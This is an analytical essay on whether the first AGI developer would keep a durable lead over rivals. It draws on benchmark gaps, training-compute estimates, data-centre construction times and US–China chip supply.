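In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against governments that drop safety rules to win an AI race. According to Abiri, this policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly erase. Abiri calls this the "durable lead assumption" and cites evidence from the competition between the United States and China. The figures below, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, show the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one, but run only to early 2025.

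| Test | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and MATH consists of competition math problems. While the gaps between American and Chinese models on these benchmarks closed, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. It also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

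Abiri argues that rivals catch up mainly because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so fast. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model after spending about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. Abiri adds that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Even without theft, rivals also get ideas from researchers who change jobs and from models that developers publish.

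All this is evidence against premise 3, and better evidence than an argument about what ought to happen. The benchmark figures probably exaggerate the convergence, though. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is much better at harder work. By the end of 2024 the leading models were close to that point on both MMLU and MATH. The comparison also covers only models that the public could use. If American developers had stronger unreleased models, the real gap was larger.

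Differences in test scores also do not show how many months China was behind. In May 2026 Anthropic still put the American lead at several months or more, so the near-tie in scores in early 2025 did not mean the lead had disappeared.

The tenfold figure has little bearing on premise 1, because no American developer had the whole of its country's compute to train with.

### Concentrating a smaller stock of chips

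The first AGI will probably use a small part of the computing power in the country that builds it. The rest will be serving customers, running experiments or working for other companies. A rival country with far less computing power in total could catch up by putting most of it into one run, even if premise 3 holds and there is no way to build AGI with less compute.

Suppose the first AGI takes 5% of the computing that all American AI data centres can do in a year, and that China has a tenth as much compute as the United States. In a year, China's chips can then do 10% of what America's can. The run would take half of that, so China could repeat it in six months with all its chips, or in a year with half of them. In general:

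months needed = 12 × share of the leading country's annual compute × national compute gap

The table shows how long a rival would need if it used every chip it had.

| Share used by the first AGI | Fivefold gap | Tenfold gap | Twentyfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 5% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

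None of these shares is a forecast. But OpenAI's final runs accounted for less than a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024, and OpenAI is one of several large American developers, so 5% of the national total is not absurdly low. If that figure is about right, premise 2 fails for a country with a tenth of the compute, which would need well under a year, but the premise holds if AGI takes a fifth of the leading country's compute.

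The calculation assumes that the rival knows the method from the start. Otherwise it also has to do the research, which could take far more compute than the final run. If the final run uses about a tenth of the compute needed to develop a model, as it did at OpenAI, repeating the whole programme would take five years instead of six months. A follower would not have to repeat every failed experiment, so five years is close to a worst case.

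Alexander's late-2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most advances by either country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If that remains true of AGI, the six-month clock starts soon after the first success. However, a developer that has just built AGI would have strong reason to guard the details more closely than before, and a rival may learn that AGI is possible long before it learns how to build it.

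The rival's government would also have to take the chips from their current users and run a single job on them, even though the chips vary in type and are spread across many data centres. China's government could probably order this more easily than most. A private company could similarly free up chips by stopping some of its experiments and turning customers away, but it would lose income it needs to pay for the chips.

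Premise 4 still holds despite all this. When the rival finishes its run, it has an equal system but only a tenth of the leading country's chips, so it can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. It has also spent most of its computing power on that run for six months. The leading country can concentrate its compute too. If the first AGI took 5% of a year's American computing, a national project that used the full year's computing could train the next system with twenty times as much.

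## How much larger the first AGI's training run would be

Premise 1 is that the first AGI will come out of a training run far larger than the next largest. A rival could close a twofold gap by postponing some experiments, so a gap that small would hardly be enough. A hundredfold gap would be much harder to close. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. So far, the gaps between leading developers have been much closer to twofold than to a hundredfold.

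### The largest runs since GPT-3

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SpaceXAI was still called xAI when it released the Grok models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Calculated from published design |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from published design |
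| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Feb 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision, probably too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
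| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Approximate |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Sep 2026 | about 8 × 10²⁶ | Speculative, from chip numbers |

GPT-3 and PaLM fall below the list's threshold, but their developers published the parameter and token counts, so their training compute can be calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Epoch AI calls the GPT-4 estimate speculative on its methods page, a less confident rating than the one in the list.

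OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but one can estimate it from the number of chips. Siegler quotes Aidan Clark of OpenAI, who said that Astra was the first model the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips), at its Stargate site in Texas. Jensen Huang gave about the same number in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* and identified the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, count one such chip as about 2.5 H100s, and an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation, the training compute was

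100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A longer run or faster, less precise arithmetic could easily double this estimate, and 30% utilisation would cut it by a quarter. The number of chips is at least consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the Texas data centre had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s from December 2025 until the following spring.

The next table compares the largest known run at each date with the largest by any other developer.

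| Date | Largest known run | Next developer's largest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | PaLM | 8 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | GPT-4.5 | 7, or close to 1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.5 | 3.3, or close to 1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4 | 1.6 (speculative) |

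Both ratios for 2025 depend on GPT-4.5. By the listed figure, Grok-3's training run was seven times larger than GPT-4.5's. But elsewhere in that list, Epoch AI groups the two together as "next-generation" models. In a later article, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million, and this suggests a run of nearly the same size. The low figure may have been estimated from test scores, which would understate the compute of a model as disappointing for its size as GPT-4.5. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

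That leaves GPT-4's eightfold gap as the largest well-supported one, though even that support is uncertain because the developers of both models work in secret. Google may already have been training a larger model when GPT-4 was released. Nine months later it announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used more than twice GPT-4's compute, and by August 2024 the largest runs of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI were all within a factor of 1.7 of each other.

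The ratio for September 2026 is of little use because Grok 4 was 14 months old by then, and Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their newer models for a fair comparison. The training runs for those models may have been larger than Astra's.

### What each developer could train now

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs, so they give a better idea of the possible gap in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's site estimates and construction schedules, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Texas site were due to reach about 1 million each, in October and November respectively. If each developer used its whole site for one run of the same length, the largest run would be only about 10% bigger than the next. SpaceXAI would first have to remove its other users from Colossus 2, including Anthropic and the coding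 company Cursor.

The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In that time, sites used by Google, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have held the record, none of them for as long as a year.

A developer could still surprise its rivals with a run several times larger than any known one. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training run 23 times a month, which is about as much computing as Grok 4's training run used. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, the site could have done a run three times the size of Grok 4's without any new construction.

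A developer that normally trains for three months can at most triple a run's total computation by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, presumably because a developer could instead start later with better chips and methods.

The gap in total compute is similarly small. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is only 2.2 times the bottom of its range for Google DeepMind. Anthropic, in third place, is catching up with OpenAI. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

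Total compute is also a poor guide to which developer will do the largest training run. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five big American developers at the end of 2025, but it had trained Grok 4, the largest known model of that year. It had fewer customers to serve than OpenAI, which may have made it easier to commit a large share of its chips to one run.

### Why the most capable model need not be the largest

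Grok 4 did not put xAI clearly ahead. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, it scored 147.4 and OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier, scored 148.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two were about equal. But Epoch AI estimates that o3, the model underlying o3-pro, was trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would make Grok 4's training run at least about eight times as large as o3's.

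The first AGI might come from a training run that is not the largest. GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5, is the best-documented precedent. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to the returns from post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, though it required far less additional compute.

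In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods cut a developer's pretraining cost from $200 million to $20 million, while its post-training cost stays at $2 million.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which would have given it both advantages. Post-training has to run the model over and over on practice problems, which is slower and more expensive with a big model, and someone has to write the problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model let OpenAI try more things before the release.

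Transformer reports that AI companies had also run out of chips. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT with about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and by that pattern GPT-5 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In the summer of 2025, the largest data centre in the world had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s and would have needed more than six months for such a run at 40% utilisation.

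A saving of this kind can't be repeated for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months. Tripling it from there would roughly double total training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra did turn out to be OpenAI's largest training run.

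Premise 1 depends partly on how soon AGI arrives after someone finds a better training method. At first, a modest run using the new method can beat a huge run without it. Once everyone has adopted the method and scaled it up, larger runs have the advantage again. If the last step to AGI is a new method, its discoverer may well use it first in a run of ordinary size, because it would be risky to commit a million chips for several months to a barely tested technique.

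### Who holds the world's compute

Between countries the gap is larger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. American companies were therefore buying about 6.4 times as much new compute as Chinese ones, so the fivefold gap between the two countries' chip shares was not about to close.

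The group's scenario nevertheless puts China only three to six months behind through 2028, because no developer trains on a whole country's compute. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's total and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and soon has 10% of the world's compute in a single national project. The leading American company grows to 15 or 20% over the same period. It then has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole has five times as much as China.

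The AI Futures Project bases the three to six months partly on that ratio and partly on how easily companies learn each other's methods. It considers its assumptions generous to China, because it assumes that China centralises almost all its compute within about a year while the United States barely centralises its own. Without pooling, OpenAI would have five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, according to the project's figures.

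Cottier and Bye used satellite images from August 2026 to study one of China's main sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Combined with Huawei's chip sales, this suggested about 113,000 working AI chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, in the US, has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 31.

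Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for an Alibaba site at Zhangbei is higher, at 130,000 H100 equivalents, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 8.5. China could still pool many smaller sites for one project, but a single site of Horinger's size, used for nothing else, could do only about half of Grok 4's training run in 90 days.

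More recent estimates put the national gap above a factor of five. Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, puts it at roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine but estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a leading Chinese one. The gap between developers is the relevant one for premise 1 unless one of the governments merges its developers.

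The gap in new chips is larger still. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in a Hudson Institute article, estimates an even wider gap. It projects that American companies would produce compute equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, which is 43 to 111 times as much as Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000.

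If China had to rely on Huawei alone for years, the total gap would move towards these ratios as older chips wore out. But Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips bought before the controls or smuggled in afterwards, and American companies sell part of their output abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion data centre by then, about 26 times as many.

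### What could make one run a hundred times larger

Suppose a developer wanted to train with a hundred times Astra's compute, in the same three months. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, gives an idea of the price. It cost about $35 billion and uses 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same rates:

| | Astra | Hundredfold run | For comparison |
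|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 25 million | 6.1 million used by the five big American developers (end of 2025) |
| Cost of data centres | $12.5 billion | $1.25 trillion | $650 billion of planned spending by four American technology giants (2026) |
| Power | 0.4 gigawatts | 39 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts used by OpenAI (end of 2025) |

The $650 billion that Brookings reports for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft combined would pay for about half of the hundredfold run. Even with twice the money, enough chips would not yet exist. The Institute for Progress's figure for American production in 2026 is equivalent to about 17 million H100s, so making the 25 million needed would take around 17 months, even if every chip went to this run. New data centres also take about a year to build.

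A developer could not physically increase its training compute a hundredfold within months, and doing so gets harder as the leading runs grow. Near the end of the decade, a leading training system might use 5 gigawatts. A hundred times that is 500 gigawatts, about the average electricity use of the United States. The developer would also run out of text for pretraining. The usual rule is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute requires about ten times as much text.

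A developer could spread the training over nine months, which would take a third as many chips, about 8 million H100 equivalents. A determined government could perhaps assemble that many. But if the project took 18 months from the decision to the finished model, and rivals' training runs kept growing fivefold a year, those runs would by then be 11 times the size of Astra's. The hundredfold jump would leave the developer's run about nine times larger than its rivals'.

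A company can also grow by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may do this quickly over the next few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. A company with 10% of the world's compute can increase its compute at most tenfold this way.

#### A merged national project

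Merging the American developers would widen the gap without any new chips. The five largest together had about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI has 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese developer, the merged project would have about 12 times as much. If the project also took every other AI chip in the country, it would have about 75 times DeepSeek's compute, based on the AI Futures Project's figures for shares of the world's compute. But such a merger would give China an obvious reason to pool its own chips. If the resulting Chinese project had 10% of the world's compute, the American project would have 7.5 times as much.

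The merged project could widen the gap further by putting a larger share of its compute into one run. Suppose it had 12 times the compute of its nearest rival and used all of it for a single run, while the rival still used a tenth of its own, a larger share than OpenAI's final runs took in 2024. The merged project's run would then be 120 times the size of its rival's. This is probably the most realistic way to get a hundredfold gap, but the rival could cut the gap to 12 times just by putting all its own compute into one run too.

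#### Joining scattered data centres

A run of that size would also have to use chips in many places at once. In pretraining, the chips must repeatedly combine their updates to the model, so slow connections between sites leave them idle. Post-training for reasoning may be easier to spread out, because much of the work consists of copies of the model attempting problems separately and sending back their results. No one has yet shown that this works across most of a country's chips, or that it would produce a proportionally better model.

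If a developer did find a way, it could gain a lot quickly. OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 was about seven times what it used to pretrain Astra. If OpenAI then had 5 to 10% of the world's compute, as the AI Futures Project estimated for an earlier date, the world's total was about 70 to 140 times what Astra's pretraining used. A run 100 times as large as Astra's would have taken nearly every AI chip in the world. Both the supply of chips and rivals' training runs have grown since then.

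An AGI might itself work out how to use scattered chips, and its owner could then outbid other users for them. That would come too late to make the first AGI's training run larger, but it would help the owner afterwards, which bears on premise 4.

#### A new method that only one developer scales up

Yudkowsky's case, in which one developer bets on a method that others neglect, needs far fewer chips. This could have happened with reasoning methods. When post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could have increased post-training compute a hundredfold while only about doubling its total training compute. It would have temporarily had a hundredfold lead in the compute that mattered most. A rival that understood what was happening would have needed eight months to do the same if it increased its post-training compute tenfold every four months.

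## How long a rival needs to build and run an equal system

A rival that already has enough chips can repeat the first AGI's training run as soon as it knows the method. One with too few chips must first raise money, order hardware, secure a power supply, put up buildings and install everything. Whether this takes a year or more, as premise 2 requires, depends mostly on how many of these stages the rival can skip.

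Larger training runs take more steps to prepare. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers once needed only to rent small amounts of compute. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of chips, which meant long negotiations and a wait for delivery. Further growth requires new data centres and more chip factories.

### From money to working chips

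A gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A company that lenders trust can raise this much in months. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of new infrastructure when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, and lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, helped by promising to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion carried 5.75% annual interest, while lenders wanted 8.5% on a riskier portion without the guarantee. A company that had just lost the race to AGI might struggle to find such a guarantor, although proof that AGI is possible could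 also make lenders more willing to lend.

Chips take longer to arrive. Anthropic's lenders pay for just over a gigawatt of hardware in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the racks are ready. The first racks can start work long before the last ones arrive. But if chipmakers have no spare capacity, a rival has to outbid other customers or wait for new factories, which take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, according to figures Sytsma collects.

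The fastest well-known data centre project is xAI's first Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. Elon Musk said it took 122 days from start to finish (Fortune, 2024). But xAI put it in an empty factory, and it had less than a tenth of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now. The best recent projects suggest that a site of about a gigawatt would need nine months for buildings, substations and cooling, then two or three months to install the hardware. That fits Epoch AI's projection, reported by Quartz (2026), that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, faster than the other four sites due to reach that size in 2026.

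Most projects are slower. The research firm Sightline Climate puts the typical build time at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that build times on Epoch AI's list of very large sites range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Sytsma's range for data centres in general is 1.25 to 5.5 years. Build times vary partly because they are measured to different stages of completion. A campus can start work in its first building long before the last one is ready, and Epoch AI expected that gap to be 18 months at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

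Installing the hardware has become quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to get delivered hardware working in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, as You notes. But the building also needs fitting out and wiring, so Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation.

The time needed to secure power varies widely. For Colossus 2, xAI bought the site of an old power plant across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. Developers without such a shortcut can wait much longer for a grid connection. Sightline warned in February 2026 that up to half of the data centres due that year could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. More than a quarter of those due in 2025 were late.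 A separate analysis of satellite images, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, suggested that about 40% of the American sites due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months, though the companies deny this.

### Training, tuning and testing

GPT-4's pretraining took 90 to 100 days, and some much larger models may not take longer. Musk said in April 2026 that pretraining a model with 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2 would take about two months, according to the personal blog alby13 (2026). However, Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would last more than seven months by the end of 2026.

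Post-training and testing have recently taken a month to six weeks. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests, on 7 April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly finished pretraining by 24 March, and OpenAI released it on 23 April (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). A commenter on *GPT-5.5 released* (2026) thought that a month would require unprecedented haste. OpenAI may have saved time by reusing post-training from earlier models.

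SpaceXAI planned an even shorter interval for Grok V9-Medium, which had finished training by 9 June and was due out in the middle of that month, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). A rival in a hurry could also use its model internally before finishing its tests. But an AGI might need far more post-training than these models did, and riskier abilities would require more tests.

Several of the stages can run at the same time, and money shortens some much more than others.

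| Stage | Time for about a gigawatt | What can overlap | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | A few months | Construction and chip deliveries | Better guarantees attract lenders |
| Chips | Just over a year, in batches | Construction, installation | Outbid other buyers |
| Power | Under a year at best, often longer | Construction | Pay for turbines or an old plant |
| Buildings and cooling | About 9 months at best | Chip and power orders | Build several sites at once |
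| Installation | Weeks to 3 months | Work on later buildings | Hire more crews |
| Pretraining | 2 to 4 months, perhaps 7 | Arrival of extra chips | Use more chips |
| Post-training and testing | 4 to 6 weeks | Early internal use | Speed up the practice, less so the tests |

### Why a rival can't make up for few chips with a very long run

Suppose a rival has an eighth of the leader's compute and wants to repeat a three-month training run. If it starts at once, the run takes 24 months. If it waits a year while methods become three times as efficient, the run takes eight months, and the rival finishes 20 months from now. Waiting gets it there four months sooner and leaves its chips free for other work during the first year.

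Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a general limit. They imagine a developer that has a fixed budget and a deadline and must decide when to start. An early start gives more training time, while a later start gives better technology. If technology improves exponentially at a rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years that ends at the deadline achieves an amount of training proportional to

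L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. In 2022, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every two and a half years, so *g* was 0.281 and the best length was about 3.6 years. Adding an estimate of algorithmic progress raised *g* to 0.822 and cut the best length to 14 or 15 months. If the developer's budget also grew while it waited, the best length fell to 6.5 months.

Algorithms have since improved faster than that estimate implied, which came from image recognition rather than language models. Epoch AI now uses yearly gains of 3-fold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware. *g* is then the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40, and the best run length is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of this figure because developers can probably add new chips during a run.

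The limit is a gentle one, as the same formula shows for runs that all end on the same day.

| Length of run | Training achieved, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A year-long run loses only 6%. A rival that already owns its chips and can't get newer ones has even less reason to wait, since only the algorithms will improve. Without hardware improvement in the calculation, the best run length is about 11 months.

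These numbers are more useful for ruling out a two-year run than for predicting how long developers will train. *Empirical evidence against "The longest training run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the theory against real runs and disputes it. A reply to the post still defends a limit of about a year, but says that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying. Hardware failures are another reason to keep runs short. When Meta trained its OPT model, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two at a time.

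### Three rivals

Imagine that a developer announces the first AGI today, after three to four months of pretraining on one site of about a gigawatt. One rival has an equal site already running, another has a third of the compute, and a newcomer has to build. The time each needs is

the longer of (preparing the site, learning the method) + pretraining + post-training and testing

The table gives the results in months. It assumes that the newcomer can get chips and power when it needs them.

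| | Equal site | A third of the compute | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the site | 0 | 0 | 11–12 |
| Pretraining | 3–4 | 9–12 | 3–4 |
| Post-training and testing | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 |
| **Total if the method is known** | **4–5.5** | **10–13.5** | **15–17.5** |
| **Total if the method takes 6 months to learn** | **10–11.5** | **16–19.5** | **15–17.5** |

Premise 2 is clearly false for the rival with an equal site if it knows the method, and about right for the rival with a third of the compute. The premise holds for the newcomer, which needs 14 to 16 months even to finish pretraining. But the newcomer can learn the method while it builds its site. If the method takes six months to learn, the newcomer catches up no later than the rival with a third of the compute, because that rival can't start its long training run until it has learned the method.

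The largest data centres of SpaceXAI, Meta and OpenAI are now close in size, so most of the companies likely to be second would already have a site about equal to the leader's. They also usually have another site under construction. A company six months into building a gigawatt site would need another 9 to 11.5 months to build and run an equal system, rather than the 15 to 17.5 months it would need from scratch.

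If the first AGI's training run were much larger than a rival could quickly match, the rival could repeat it slowly on its existing chips or build a new site and repeat it faster there. If the method is known, building is faster once the first developer has more than four or five times the rival's compute, so the option of building limits the delay. A rival with a tenth of the compute would need 30 to 40 months to pretrain on its old site, but it could finish pretraining in 14 to 16 months if it could buy the chips for a new one.

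A rival could also start training on the compute it has while it builds a new site. Say the leader pretrained for three and a half months, and a rival with a fifth of the compute starts the same run immediately. When the rival's new site opens after eleven and a half months, the run is about two-thirds done. The rival can move the partly trained model there and finish in five more weeks, while starting over would take three and a half months. But it has to commit to a method on the first day.

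All of these times would be longer if the leader's training run had been longer. After a seven-month run, the rival with an equal site would need eight months or more. The rival with a third of the compute would have to pretrain for 21 months, so it would do better to build more compute. These times are also counted from the announcement, so if the leader had already been using its system in secret for three months, its head start would be three months longer.

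### Moving, renting and combining chips

A developer that serves many customers can move some of the chips that serve them into training. If the rival with a third of the compute had as many chips serving users as it had available for training, moving all the serving chips would cut its pretraining from 9–12 months to 4.5–6 months. The rival with an equal site could do the same and finish pretraining in as little as six weeks to two months. The newcomer gains nothing from this because it has no customers.

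Few companies could devote most of their chips to a training run for long. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers were already hitting usage limits and outages because the company had too little capacity. Even a training run that uses less than half of a company's chips can be disruptive. Transformer reported You's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. A company that believed AGI was within reach might accept the loss, but its investors and customers might not.

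Renting helps the newcomer most. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat the estimated pretraining computation of GPT-6 Astra in 77 days. A newcomer that rented a site that size could skip construction. Against a leader with a million H100 equivalents, it would be in roughly the same position as the rival with a third of the compute.

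In principle, a rival could rent plenty of computing power, but after the announcement the leader would be trying to rent the same chips. The five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to You's estimate. Sevilla and colleagues point out that it makes sense for someone who needs only a small part of the market to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. But AGI would need a large part of the market, and rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

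Long contracts keep many chips off the market. Anthropic leased its new Google chips for five years, and the lease on one of the buildings that will house such hardware runs for ten, with options to extend it for ten more. A rival would have to persuade the tenant to give up its lease. The same contracts also protect rivals, because the leader can't take chips they have leased simply by offering the owner more money.

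A rival can also combine several smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across more than one cluster. In the simplest method, every site has a complete copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they calculated and average them, so the copies stay identical.

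How well training a model across several sites works depends on the connection between them. A model with 10 trillion parameters produces 20 terabytes of changes per training step, at two bytes per parameter. A link that carries 10 terabits a second needs 16 seconds to send them. If the calculations for each step take 20 seconds and the chips then wait for the changes to be sent, the chips are idle 44% of the time. A link ten times faster cuts this to 7%. Developers can also let the chips keep calculating while the data travel, or send changes less often, though both can make the training less effective.

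A rival with three sites, each a third the size of the leader's, can finish pretraining in 3 to 4 months if the network connections between them are good, instead of the 9 to 12 months it would take at one of them. A newcomer can also save time by building several smaller sites, because several small power connections are often easier to get than one large one. Anthropic's project uses five sites with 168 to 430 megawatts for computing at each, four of them under 400. Because they are being built in parallel, Anthropic doesn't depend on one developer and one local grid. A rival that already has a site equal to the leader's doesn't need to combine sites.

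### When money can't buy the chips

Construction delays hardly matter to a rival that already has an equal site, or to one with a third of the compute unless it wants to expand. The newcomer's schedule has little slack, so a three-month delay in its power supply would push its total to 18 to 20.5 months. Waiting for a new chip factory would put it at least two and a half years behind before it had trained anything, based on the shortest time in Sytsma's range.

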